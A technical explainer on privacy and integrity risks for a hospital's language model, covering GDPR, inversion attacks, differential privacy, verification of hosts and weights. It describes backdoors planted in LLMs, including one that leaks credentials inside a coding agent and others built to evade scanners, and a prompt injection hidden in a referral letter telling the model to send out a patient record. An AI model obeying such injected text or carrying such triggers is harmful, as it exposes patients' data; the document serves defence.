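The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a model if personal data remains in it. Hamburg's and Denmark's data protection authorities said that language models hold only abstract numbers and so contain no personal data, though Hamburg's commissioner reportedly abandoned this view at a court hearing in Cologne in May 2025. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national regulators. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes instead that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that regulators must decide case by case.

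A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant likelihood that someone will extract their data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, deliberately or by accident. The test covers all the means that the owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including direct access to the model and unintended disclosure. The EDPB expects a publicly available model to need different testing from one that only employees can access. The same weights could therefore count as anonymous on the supplier's servers but not inside a phone app.

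If a developer used personal data unlawfully, a regulator can order it to erase part of the dataset or, if that is impossible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model itself. Before deploying a model that still contains personal data, the hospital should also check where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found an infringement. The supplier's declaration that it complies with EU law is not conclusive.

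In a later ruling, *EDPS v SRB* (4 September 2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that data with the identifying details replaced can be personal for the organisation that holds the key and anonymous for a recipient who cannot identify anyone. McCann FitzGerald's *Signposts From Luxembourg* (2026) calls this the court's first explicit statement of the point. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft issued for consultation in July, apply the idea to a hospital that sends excerpts from patients' records to an independent research institute. The institute judges from its own position whether the data is anonymous, but a contractor working on the hospital's instructions has to judge from the hospital's position, so for the contractor the data stays personal.

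For the supplier this means up to 40 assessments. A hospital in another city may be unable to identify anyone from a memorised letter without a name, but the hospital that treated the patient last year could recognise the case. The draft offers a simpler method that ignores such differences between recipients but sometimes treats anonymous data as personal. This method suits a model that may leak anyway. The European Commission has proposed writing the recipient-based test into the GDPR, but Mondaq's *EDPB Guidelines On Anonymisation* reports that the member states' compromise text dropped the change.

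*EDPS v SRB* did not concern AI models. The courts that have examined model weights did so under copyright law, and they reached different results. On 31 July 2026 a Munich court largely upheld the German music society GEMA's claims against the music generator Suno (Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026)). The court held that a work is copied if the parameters fix it in a form that technical means can make perceptible, and it inferred memorisation from long, complex matches between songs and outputs (Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*). GEMA had won a similar case against OpenAI in November 2025, and that ruling is under appeal. In *Getty v Stability AI*, an English court found that the model's weights were not an infringing copy. The rulings conflict only in part, because the English judge accepted that memorisation can happen but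 found no evidence of it for Getty's works (Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025)). An owner who relies on the English ruling should therefore have extraction tests to show that its own model has not memorised protected works.

### What a server can read in a half-finished computation

Some patients will ask questions that the 1.5 GB phone model answers badly. For these, the supplier could run the first few layers of a larger model on the phone and the rest on its server, an arrangement called split inference. The phone then sends the server a list of numbers for each token instead of the words, but the server can usually recover the words from those numbers.

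Suppose the phone's part of the model multiplies each word's vector by the matrix [[2, 1], [0, 3]], and the vocabulary has three words: "fever" is (1, 2), "cough" is (3, 1) and "rash" is (2, 0). For "fever", the phone sends (4, 6). The server, which knows the matrix, starts with a random guess and adjusts it until multiplying it by the matrix gives (4, 6). It arrives at (1, 2), which is "fever". If the phone adds noise and sends (4.3, 5.7) instead, the server arrives at (1.2, 1.9), which is still much closer to "fever" than to the other words. Small amounts of noise therefore don't hide the word, because the server can pick the nearest one in the vocabulary.

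Fan and Wang (2026) did this with real models in *What Does the Server See?*, keeping the first five blocks of layers on the device. One of their datasets has 7,321 conversations between patients and doctors. On six Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 30 billion weights, they recovered at least 98% of the tokens in patients' questions. The lowest recovery rate was 92%, on a Falcon3 model with a billion weights. With an 8-billion-weight model and shorter general questions, the attack took about seven minutes per question on one consumer graphics card.

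They then tried two common defences, adding random noise to the numbers and setting the smallest ones to zero. The table shows what share of the tokens in the medical questions the attack still recovered.

| Defence | Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | Falcon3, 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 92% |
| Noise with variance 0.01 | 98% | 92% |
| Noise with variance 0.1 | 91% | 93% |
| Noise with variance 1 | 3% | 68% |
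| Half of the numbers set to zero | 91% | 91% |
| 70% set to zero | 73% | 86% |
| 90% set to zero | 29% | 34% |

The strongest noise stops the attack on Qwen3 but also ruins the answers. When asked why some people enjoy horror films, the model replied that an investment was expected to be profitable. Keeping more blocks on the phone helps a little. With half the numbers set to zero, recovery from Qwen3 fell from almost 100% with two blocks on the phone to 76% with seven.

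Fan and Wang also cite a proof that language models almost surely turn different inputs into different intermediate values, so in principle those values are enough to identify the input. Keeping the phone's layers secret does not reliably protect the prompt either. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) describes how an attacker who can collect known prompts with their intermediate values can train a second model to recover other prompts from theirs.

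Noise protects text better when it is targeted. Fan and Wang propose choosing noise that disrupts reconstruction as much as possible and the model's answer as little as possible. In one example, the attacker recovered only gibberish while the model still answered sensibly. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) trains small add-ons for the device's layers, which increase response time by 5.6% to 8.4%. In one example using an airline review, the attacker could tell what kind of text it was but not the flight, route or date. Revealing even the kind of text may be too much when the text is a patient's question.

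Shuffling the numbers looked more secure in theory. *PermLLM* (2024), a system for private queries, randomly reorders some intermediate values and counts more than 2¹¹⁷ possible orders, but acknowledges that it has no information-theoretic proof of security. *When Shuffling Fails* (November 2026) showed how such counts can mislead. Its attack on shuffled caches of intermediate values exploits repetition in the input. Four different rows can appear in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. If three are identical, an observer can see only where the fourth is, which leaves four possibilities. With 32 rows, 31 of them identical, the number falls from about 2.6 × 10³⁵ to 32.

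The paper recommends authenticated encryption, which also detects changes to the data. Encryption protects a cache in storage or on the network, but not values that an ordinary server is computing with. The supplier should therefore treat the numbers from the phone as if they were the patient's words. Before launch, it should run Fan and Wang's attack on its own split. If the attack recovers the patient's words, the supplier should either answer the question entirely on the phone or send it to a server protected by a TEE.

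### What a training update gives away

The 40 hospitals may want to improve the model together without pooling their letters. In federated learning, each hospital trains the model on its own letters and sends only the resulting weight changes to a central server, which combines them. Each hospital computes these changes from gradients, which measure how much the model's error would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. Gradient inversion reconstructs the letters from this information.

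For example, a one-layer model might predict a patient's risk score from age and blood pressure as *y* = 0.5 × age + 0.1 × pressure + 2. For a patient aged 68 with a pressure of 140, it predicts 50, but the true score is 46, so the error is 4. With the usual loss, half the squared error, the gradient for each weight is the error times that weight's input, and the gradient for the constant is the error itself.

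1. The hospital sends 4 × 68 = 272, 4 × 140 = 560, and 4.
2. The server divides the first two numbers by the third and gets 68 and 140.
3. It puts these into the model, gets 50, subtracts the error and has the true score as well.

Combining gradients from several patients makes each record harder to recover. Suppose a second patient, aged 50 with a pressure of 120, has an error of −2. The hospital adds the two sets of gradients and sends 172, 320 and 2. Dividing the first two numbers by the third gives an age of 86 and a pressure of 160, which fit neither patient. But real models have many more gradients, which an attacker can use to separate the records. For a deep network, the attacker guesses the inputs, computes their gradients and adjusts the guess until the gradients match those the hospital sent.

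Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) tested image classification and object detection with modern networks and found reconstruction improbable, even when the update came from a single image. Text seems more exposed. *SOMP* (2026) recovers several texts from one combined gradient, and *TIGER* (2026) targets larger batches and gradients that the sender has rounded or altered with noise. *TIGER* argues that older attacks failed in these conditions because of their own weaknesses, so their results understated the risk. That seems right for text, since an attacker can test words against a finite list of tokens, while there is no such list for a pixel's exact value. Leakage can also build up over several rounds of training, according to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion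 Defense in Federated Learning* (2026). The supplier should test with text, at the batch size and number of rounds it plans to use.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the server add up the hospitals' updates without access to any individual update. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have the updates 5, 8 and 2. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one hospital adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. The numbers are 31 for A and B, 12 for A and C, and 44 for B and C.

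- A sends 5 + 31 + 12 = 48.
- B sends 8 − 31 + 44 = 21.
- C sends 2 − 12 − 44 = −54.

The server adds these and gets 15, the true total, because the random numbers cancel. Real systems use remainders after division by a large number, so that each message on its own looks completely random. The server learns the total and nothing else about an honest hospital's update. This guarantee weakens if hospitals help the server. If 39 of the 40 do, the server can subtract their updates from the total to get the last one.

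Secure aggregation hardly affects accuracy, since the total is the same apart from rounding. It requires extra messages and a way to recover when a hospital drops out halfway and leaves its random numbers uncancelled. Hiding the individual updates also makes a deliberately harmful one harder to spot. The total can still reveal training text, and *SOMP* attacks totals of this kind. It is harder to recover text from a total over 40 hospitals than from one hospital's update, but secure aggregation does not itself limit what the total reveals.

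### Differential privacy

Differential privacy does set such a limit. It requires that adding or removing one record can barely change the probability of any result. In the usual notation, a training method *M* satisfies it if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record and any set *S* of possible results,

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

A smaller ε gives more privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient's letter was in the training data. Ignoring δ, seeing the model can raise that estimate to at most 52% if ε is 0.1, 73% if ε is 1, and 99.97% if ε is 8. These limits hold whatever else the attacker knows and however they examine the weights, so they also apply to the extraction and membership attacks on a model that has left the hospital. A supplier's claim of differential privacy therefore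 tells the hospital very little unless it includes the value of ε.

During training, the software computes a separate gradient for each letter, shortens any that exceed a set length, sums all the gradients and adds random noise. The final ε depends on the amount of noise, the share of the letters used in each step and the number of steps.

The noise reduces accuracy, especially for large models and small datasets. Suppose the maximum length is 1, the noise for each weight has a standard deviation of 1, and each step averages 10,000 letters. The noise in the average is then 0.0001 per weight. Over 3 billion weights, it adds up to a length of 0.0001 × √3,000,000,000, or about 5.5, while the real average can be no longer than 1. For an add-on with 3 million weights, the noise has a length of only 0.17, but with 100 letters per step it grows to 17. Noise partly cancels over many steps, so training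 can succeed in worse conditions than these figures suggest, but the hospitals should still train a small add-on and use large batches.

The loss of accuracy varies by task, so the hospitals have to measure it by training with and without noise and comparing the resulting letters. They should check rare conditions separately, because limiting the influence of each record also means the model will learn little about a disease that appears in only one.

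Two details can undo the guarantee: what it covers and who adds the noise. If it covers single letters and a patient has 20 of them, an ε of 0.5 per letter becomes 10 for the patient. If the server adds the noise, the hospitals have to trust it with the exact total. If each of the 40 hospitals adds the full amount, the total has √40, or about 6.3, times as much noise as necessary. With secure aggregation, each hospital can add one fortieth of the variance, which gives the total the right amount of noise without revealing any honest hospital's exact update. If some hospitals might leave out their share, the others have to add more.

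Differential privacy that protects individual patients does not hide facts about a whole hospital, such as the proportion of its patients with a certain infection. Vassilev and colleagues list attacks that infer such facts separately, as property inference. A hospital that regards these figures as confidential needs a guarantee that treats all its data as one record, which requires far more noise.

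### Indexes, caches and logs

The most obvious copies of patients' data are stored outside the model. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* points out that a retrieval index stores actual copies of documents, and that logs and caches also hold copies, though these are typically short-lived and of secondary importance. That may be fair for copyright, but in a hospital, a log of clinicians' questions can be as sensitive as the patient's record, and an administrator may keep it for years to investigate errors.

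An index usually also stores a vector for each document, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that the software can find related passages. Deleting the document is not enough to protect its text if the vector remains. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers trained a model to rebuild text from such vectors by refining a guess step by step.

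The hospital can test for leftover copies with an invented patient. It enters the record, asks the model about it, deletes the record, and then searches the index, the vectors, the caches, the logs and the backups for the name. Ordinary data management can fix the problems this reveals. The hospital can give the index the same access rights as the original records, set a fixed expiry date for every cache and log, and encrypt each store with a separate key, so that destroying every copy of the key also makes old backups unreadable.

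### Why deletion stops at the copies the owner can reach

A patient may ask for the deletion of a letter that the supplier used in training. If the law requires deletion, the request applies to more copies than either side controls.

| Copy | Who can delete it | What anyone can check |
|---|---|---|
| Record, index and vectors | Hospital | An auditor can search the known systems |
| Logs, caches and backups | Hospital and its contractors | Same, if the list of systems is complete |
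| Supplier's training set | Supplier | Same |
| Weights on the supplier's servers | Supplier, by retraining without the letter | Training records, and tests that try to extract the letter |
| Weights at 40 hospitals | Each hospital | Which version is in use, but not whether an old copy exists |
| Weights on patients' phones | Each patient | Nothing, once a phone is offline or the file has been copied |

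The EDPB notes that the GDPR may require a developer that has to erase data to notify those who deploy its model. The supplier may therefore have to tell 40 hospitals, and each hospital may have to act. But meeting these duties doesn't prove that the old file is gone, and it does nothing about copies whose holders are unknown.

Machine unlearning, which removes one letter's influence from existing weights, would take less computation than retraining. Lawyers and policy specialists quoted in *Individual privacy gets into AI tangle* (Mishra, 2026) say that it cannot yet guarantee complete removal. They were discussing a Delhi High Court judgment of 29 May 2026, which let people ask for their personal details in online court records to be removed or masked but left open what this means for AI. Several of them recommend filters that stop a model from repeating the information. A filter is reasonable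 on the supplier's servers but close to useless on a phone, where the user can run the weights without it. An updated model may even draw attention to what was removed, since someone with both versions can look for text that is probable under the old one but not the new one.

Data that patients may later want deleted therefore belongs in the index, where the hospital can delete it, and not in the weights.

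### Apple's and Google's private clouds

Phone users face the opposite problem when their phone sends a question to a larger model. The model runs on the provider's hardware, so users have to trust the provider with their data. Apple and Google have each built a service meant to reduce how much trust this requires.

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 on servers with its own chips. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how Apple is now extending it to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA processors, Intel TDX and a Google security chip. The servers must keep no data after answering, give nobody privileged access while they run, and make it impractical to single out one user. Apple publishes the servers' software for inspection and says its devices send data only to servers running software it has approved.

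The extension puts Apple users' data on the kind of hardware that TEE.fail and DDRop attacked. In response, Apple keeps a public-style, append-only ledger of every Google machine in the service. It also bases attestation of the most sensitive parts on at least two independent vendors, so a forged Intel report alone should not be enough to pass. Outside researchers can get access to live machines through Apple's bounty programme. These commitments are stronger than those of most cloud services, but the description of them is Apple's own. Apple cites no outside audit in its announcement, and says that the Google version would reach its full protections only gradually during a summer preview.

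Google commissioned the security firm NCC Group to audit its Private AI Compute system. Ten consultants spent a total of 100 person-days on the audit, which was published on 11 November 2025 (NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025)). *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) traces a request through the system. The phone encrypts the request for a front-end server running in a TEE. That server passes it through another protected server to Google's AI chips, and a further protected server filters the answer before it returns to the phone. A central system called Borg Prime checks each server's attestation and issues the token that lets the other servers trust it. A separate relay hides the user's internet address.

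The auditors reported several weaknesses and rated the exploitability of the main ones as low or undetermined. Timing differences at the relay might reveal who sent a request under particular conditions, though Google replied that traffic from many users makes this hard. Two components were open to attacks that would block the service without exposing data. The library that sets up encrypted sessions did not bind the full exchange of messages, which might allow attacks on the protocol. The audit did not cover the phone apps or the underlying platform based on AMD SEV-SNP, so it gives no assurance against the hardware attacks on AMD's processors.

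Anderson and colleagues judge that the design protects users well against a rogue administrator. Their main conclusion, however, is that Google as a whole could still expose users' data, for example by having Borg Prime approve an altered front-end server that sends copies elsewhere. They consider this power unavoidable because Google also builds the chips that process the readable data. They knew of no commercially reasonable safeguard that Google had left out.

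Outsiders could at least make such a change harder to hide. At the time of the audit, Google published digests of the programs its servers run and planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence later. A hospital that lets staff use such a service for patients' questions relies on Google's conduct and the contract until outsiders can also read the programs and match them to the running servers.

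## Checking that the model and its answers have not been altered

Outsiders can check that a provider's servers are running the published programs, but a hospital also needs to know whether the model file is the one the supplier published, whether the machine used that file to write a particular letter, and whether the model behaves safely. Each question needs its own evidence, because a hospital can receive a perfect copy of a sabotaged model, and a hosting company can store the right file but answer with a cheaper model. Even when the model and the machine are sound, the model can obey an instruction that someone hid in a patient's record.

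### Hashes, signatures and provenance

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit digest. Changing one weight produces a completely different digest, and finding another file with the same digest would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. At 1 GB per second, the hospital can compute the digest of the supplier's 70 GB file in 70 seconds and compare it with the published value. This comparison can't be relied on to detect tampering if the file and the published digest came from the same download page, because whoever replaced the file could replace the digest too.

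Digital signatures remove this weakness. The supplier signs the digest with a private key, and the hospital checks the signature with a public key it received earlier, perhaps with the contract. In practice, the supplier signs a manifest that lists every file in the package with its digest.

The manifest has to cover the base weights, any adapters, and smaller files such as the tokenizer and chat template. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that an altered tokenizer can split dangerous words differently and that a package can contain code that runs when someone loads the model. The chat template arranges the conversation into the form the model expects, and altering it leaves the weights unchanged, so a check of the weights alone would miss the change. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation*, on work with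 Fujitsu, describes a template that secretly adds instructions when the user's question contains a trigger phrase and leaves other questions alone.

The hospital should verify the signature before it opens any file. Developers have often distributed models in Pickle, a format whose files can run arbitrary code when loaded. Help Net Security reports that attackers have used it to hide malicious programs. A format that holds only numbers and their labels avoids this risk.

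A valid signature shows that someone with the supplier's key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but that person may have stolen the key. To check how the supplier made the model, the hospital also needs a provenance record naming the public model the supplier started from, the training data, the training program and the machine that ran it. Microsoft proposes that the hospital check this build machine in the same way as the machine that will run the model, and follow the evidence back to hardware it accepts. PAL\*M, the system for attesting a model's properties, could supply some of that evidence without revealing the training letters.

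Microsoft and NVIDIA put provenance ahead of testing in their joint October 2026 paper on open-weight models, arguing that tests show how a file behaves but cannot establish which file it is. An organisation that receives an unsigned model should therefore record the model's integrity as an open risk. The companies also warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without changing its scores on ordinary tasks. The paper sorts risks into five categories and 30 narrower types. On 1 December NVIDIA followed the paper with Model Risk Bench, a set of tools that, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*, combines shared risk definitions with evaluations and further training. These tools help a buyer measure a model's behaviour but cannot replace checking its signature.

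### Backdoors in weight files

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In October 2026 the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to plant one in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. When the model ran inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it disclosed a project's credentials as soon as the trigger phrase appeared. The word "abliterated" in the title of ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* describes models that someone has deliberately altered so that they can't refuse requests. Wanting such a model is the most common reason people download altered weights without checking them.

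The alteration can be very small. *BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), the second study by Pillar Security and Fujitsu, describes an attack on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 176 billion weights. The model keeps part of what it has learned in a large lookup table, and a small group of weights controls how values from the table enter the rest of the computation. The researchers changed only these 32.8 million weights, or 0.019% of the model. They made two altered versions, each trained and tested on a different set of harmful requests.

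| Model and input | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmful answers, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original, trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered, trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

Without the trigger, the altered model was no more dangerous than the original. It also answered 84 of 100 simple factual questions correctly, against 87 for the original, a gap too small to raise suspicion. The lookup table and the main part of the model were unchanged, so the altered model would have passed a check limited to those. Fogel and colleagues built a program that checks every relevant file against a signed manifest, and it rejected the altered model. They note that the program would accept a model that was already malicious when its publisher signed it.

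An attacker may not need to train a model to plant a backdoor in it. Microsoft's Lazarus technique changes fewer than ten neurons that the model rarely uses, so that a trigger such as a date makes the model output the attacker's command. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that Microsoft has not seen criminals use the technique. The attacker must be able to write to the stored weights, which a stolen account or a compromised storage system would allow.

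Testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor by chance. Fogel and colleagues used the trigger ZQV-7192. About 176 million strings (26³ × 10⁴) have this form of three capital letters, a hyphen and four digits, and trying one a second would take more than five years. A tester would also have to guess the form. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes planting the same backdoor in five open-weight models with a trigger made of many small cues in the context, so there was no fixed string to find.

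Microsoft's scanner is designed to find a backdoor's trigger phrase without guessing it. Models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, so the scanner extracts memorised text and searches it for phrases that make the model behave unusually. One sign is that the model's attention focuses on the phrase in isolation and its output becomes much less random. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger always produces the same output.

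Other attacks are designed to evade scanners. MetaBackdoor is triggered by the length of the input, so scanners have no trigger phrase to find. BadBone, which targets image models, stays inactive until a customer adapts the model through prompt learning. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) reports that in tests, two well-known scanners rated all six poisoned models as clean, although the trigger fooled the adapted models almost 99% of the time. On an edge machine, the chip may also be part of the attack. HAMLOCK changes at most three neurons and puts the rest of the backdoor in circuits on a tampered chip. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) reports that its simplest version misclassified every triggered image on that chip and less than 1% of them elsewhere. A buyer of medical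 devices should therefore test the model on the device that will run it.

Comparing the weights with a trusted original is more reliable. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while implanting a neuron usually changes a few of them by a large amount. The comparison should therefore catch edits like Lazarus, but it is less likely to catch a backdoor added by fine-tuning, since those changes would be spread out too.

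In the hospital example, the supplier has to make this comparison because the hospital is not allowed to read the weights. The supplier should download its base model from the original developer, verify the signature, and compare each new version with the last. It should not rely on its own fine-tuning to remove a backdoor from the base model. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) reports that in tests of MetaBackdoor, the attack still worked about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task. As few as 90 poisoned examples were enough to plant it, so the supplier also has to vet the letters it uses for training. The hospital can ask for the results of the comparison, preferably one that ran inside an attested machine.

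### Bits that flip after the check

The weights can also change after the machine has loaded them. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory so rapidly that electrical interference changes bits in neighbouring rows, which may belong to someone else. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) first showed this on a separate graphics processor, an NVIDIA A6000. They flipped eight bits across the four areas of memory they attacked.

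Flipping one bit in a model's weights can ruin the model. A 16-bit floating-point number uses five of its bits for the exponent. For a weight of 0.5, those bits are 01110. Flipping the first gives 11110, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶ and turns 0.5 into 32,768. That weight then dominates the sums its layer computes. Across five image-recognition models, a flip of this kind cut accuracy by 56% to 80%. The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* reports that accuracy fell from 80% to 0.1% in the worst case.

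NVIDIA recommended switching on error correction, which stores extra bits to repair single flips and can slow machine learning by up to 10%. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack that overcame this defence about a year later. The attack produced up to 23,500 times as many flips by concentrating on the rows next to the target. With error correction on, it caused an unrepairable error about once an hour, and each one crashed the GPU. It also gained full control of the computer despite the correction, partly because the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after it detects an error.

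Both attacks require the attacker to run a program on the same GPU. NVIDIA's configuration for the hospital makes that difficult because each GPU belongs to one sealed virtual machine that runs only approved software. The danger is greater where several customers share a GPU. Both teams tested older cards than those in NVIDIA's configuration. The hospital should still leave error correction on. The supplier's software can also periodically recompute the digest of the weights in memory, since a bit flipped there would not change a digest taken from the disk.

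### Catching a host that answers from another model

Suppose the supplier pays a hosting company to run the larger model that answers patients' hardest questions. The company could save money by using a smaller model, or the right model at fewer bits per weight, for some answers. It could also accidentally misconfigure its software. In either case, the supplier sees only the text of the answers.

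Moonshot had this problem with its open-weight Kimi models, which many companies host. In September 2025 it published a test called K2 Vendor Verifier, which sends the same requests to Moonshot's own service and to outside hosts. The test measures how often the model decides to call an external tool, such as a search program, and whether the call is correctly formatted. In an early round of 2,000 requests, Moonshot's service made about 520 tool calls, all valid. Several hosts came close, but the weakest made fewer than 100. A customer of that host whose software depended on tool calls would have concluded that Kimi was a poor model.

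The test can detect a difference but not identify its cause, which may be compressed weights, a wrong chat template or a fault in the software that reads tool calls. If the test is public, a dishonest host can recognise its requests and send only those to the right model. The supplier should therefore choose its checks at random and mix them into ordinary traffic.

The supplier needs more checks to detect a smaller share of substituted answers. If 5% of answers come from another model, each randomly chosen answer has a 95% chance of being genuine. With 60 independent checks that always recognise a substitute, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. For a substituted share *p*, a 95% chance of detection takes about 3/*p* checks, so a share of 1% takes about 300.

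In practice, a single check is rarely conclusive. If each check recognises only half of the substitutes, 60 checks detect substitution 78% of the time, and the supplier needs 119 to get back to 95%. If a check wrongly flags 1% of genuine answers, 60 checks on an honest host raise at least one false alarm 45% of the time. The supplier should decide in advance how many alarms justify an accusation, and confirm them with a stronger method.

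### Statistical tests

A statistical test compares many answers from the host with many from a trusted copy. Since a model picks its tokens at random, two honest copies give different texts, but the texts should follow the same pattern. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a measure of similarity *k* between two texts and computed

average *k*(trusted, trusted) + average *k*(host, host) − 2 × average *k*(trusted, host).

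The test compares a set of the host's answers with a set from a trusted copy of the model. The result is close to zero if both sets come from the same model, and it rises if the host's answers resemble each other more than they resemble the trusted ones. The test found that 11 of 31 commercial services running four of Meta's Llama models differed from Meta's published weights.

A customer can compare the model's text answers with trusted answers without the host's help, provided someone supplies the trusted answers. This test works best against a host that always uses the wrong model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that text-based tests struggle when the host uses a slightly compressed version or substitutes another model for only some requests. If the host substitutes another model for 5% of requests, the other 95% of the sample hides the difference.

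### Recomputing a sample of answers

Someone who has the approved model's weights can check whether an individual answer came from that model. Checking an answer takes far less work than generating it, because the checker already has the whole text and can process all the tokens together. The checker calculates the probability that the approved model assigns to each token. An answer with many improbable tokens probably came from another model.

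Exact agreement is hard to get because processors round their results. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. A busy server may add numbers in a different order from a quiet one, and a tiny difference can change which token scores highest. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines asked a Qwen3 model the same question 1,000 times with random choice switched off and got 80 different answers. Software that always adds in the same order made all 1,000 answers identical but ran more slowly.

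Most verifiers instead allow for small differences. *DiFR* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the checker the random numbers the host used to pick its tokens. The checker can then predict nearly every token. It detected a model compressed to four bits per weight almost perfectly from about 300 tokens. *TOPLOC* (2025), from the company Prime Intellect, has the host save a condensed record of the model's internal values. The record takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, so a 500-token letter needs about 4 KB.

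Recomputing 1% of the answers takes the supplier less than 1% of the computing that the host uses. But the checker has to see the questions, which here come from patients. To avoid exposing them, the supplier could use invented questions that look real, or recompute the answers to real ones inside a TEE. A hospital cannot check the supplier's model this way itself because it cannot read the weights. It would have to appoint an auditor whom the supplier trusts with them.

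### Attested answers and zero-knowledge proofs

Attested inference lets the supplier verify which model produced each answer, provided the hardware is sound. The protected software includes the digest of the weights in its attestation and signs every answer with a key that exists only inside the TEE. Like confidential computing in general, this reduces throughput by a few per cent and is vulnerable to a host that physically attacks its own servers.

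A zero-knowledge proof does not require trust in the hardware. The host first publishes a commitment, a short value that ties the host to one set of weights without revealing them. It then sends each answer with a proof that those weights produced the answer.

Such proofs work because checking a calculation can take much less effort than doing it. For example, a host might claim that [[2, 1], [0, 3]] × [[1, 3], [2, 1]] = [[4, 7], [6, 3]].

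1. The checker picks a random vector, say (1, 2).
2. It multiplies the second matrix by the vector and gets (7, 4), then multiplies the first matrix by that and gets (18, 12).
3. It multiplies the claimed product by (1, 2) and also gets (18, 12), so it accepts.

If the host had written 8 in place of 7, the last step would have given (20, 12). For two matrices with *n* rows and columns, this check takes about 3*n*² multiplications, while computing the product the ordinary way takes *n*³. Real proofs use related random checks for the whole model and add cryptography that hides the weights, so a hospital could itself verify the supplier's secret model.

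Making the proof is the slow part. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights, though the proof was smaller than 200 KB. *zkGPT* (2025) proved a run of the much smaller GPT-2 in under 25 seconds. If *zkLLM*'s time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a proof for the 70-billion-weight model would take about 80 minutes. Even if proving became ten times faster, each letter would still take about 8 minutes. That might be acceptable for a few disputed letters, but not for every letter on a ward.

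| Method | What the checker needs | Extra cost | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test | Many answers from the host and from a trusted copy | The queries | Rare substitution, or a host that recognises the test |
| Recomputation | Weights, questions and settings | Part of one run for each answer checked | Changes smaller than the rounding differences |
| Attested inference | Approved measurements and the chip makers' certificates | A few per cent of throughput | Physical attack on the hardware |
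| Zero-knowledge proof | The commitment and the proof | Minutes or more per answer for large models | Little except a flaw in the proof system |

The supplier should require its hosting company to provide an attestation for every answer, and should recompute a random sample of the answers. Recomputation does not depend on the host's chips, so it can expose forged attestations if the host uses them to cheat often enough.

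### An intact model that reads a poisoned document

None of these methods shows that an answer is safe. In a prompt injection attack, for example, someone could add a sentence to a referral letter in the hospital's retrieval index, telling the model to send the patient's full record to an outside address. The model file would match its signature, the TEE would pass attestation, and a zero-knowledge proof would confirm that the approved weights produced the output. The model might still follow the added instruction, because it receives the clinician's request and the letter as one sequence of tokens and cannot reliably distinguish instructions from quoted text.

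A signature can prove that the letter came from another hospital, but not that its text is safe for a model to read. Filters catch some hostile instructions, but attackers can reword others to evade them. Microsoft advises designers to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit what the model can do afterwards.

The limit comes from a mediator, an ordinary program outside the model that applies fixed rules. The model can only propose an action, and the mediator decides whether to carry it out. In the letter-writing program it could work like this:

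1. The model proposes to send letter 481 to a named family doctor.
2. The mediator checks that sending a letter is on the list of permitted actions. Exporting a record is not, so it would stop there in the attack above.
3. It checks that the letter belongs to the patient whose record the clinician has open, and looks up the doctor's address in the hospital's register without using any address from the model.
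4. It checks that the program has not exceeded its limit, say 20 letters an hour.
5. It waits for the clinician's approval, and only then uses the password for the mail system, which the model never receives.

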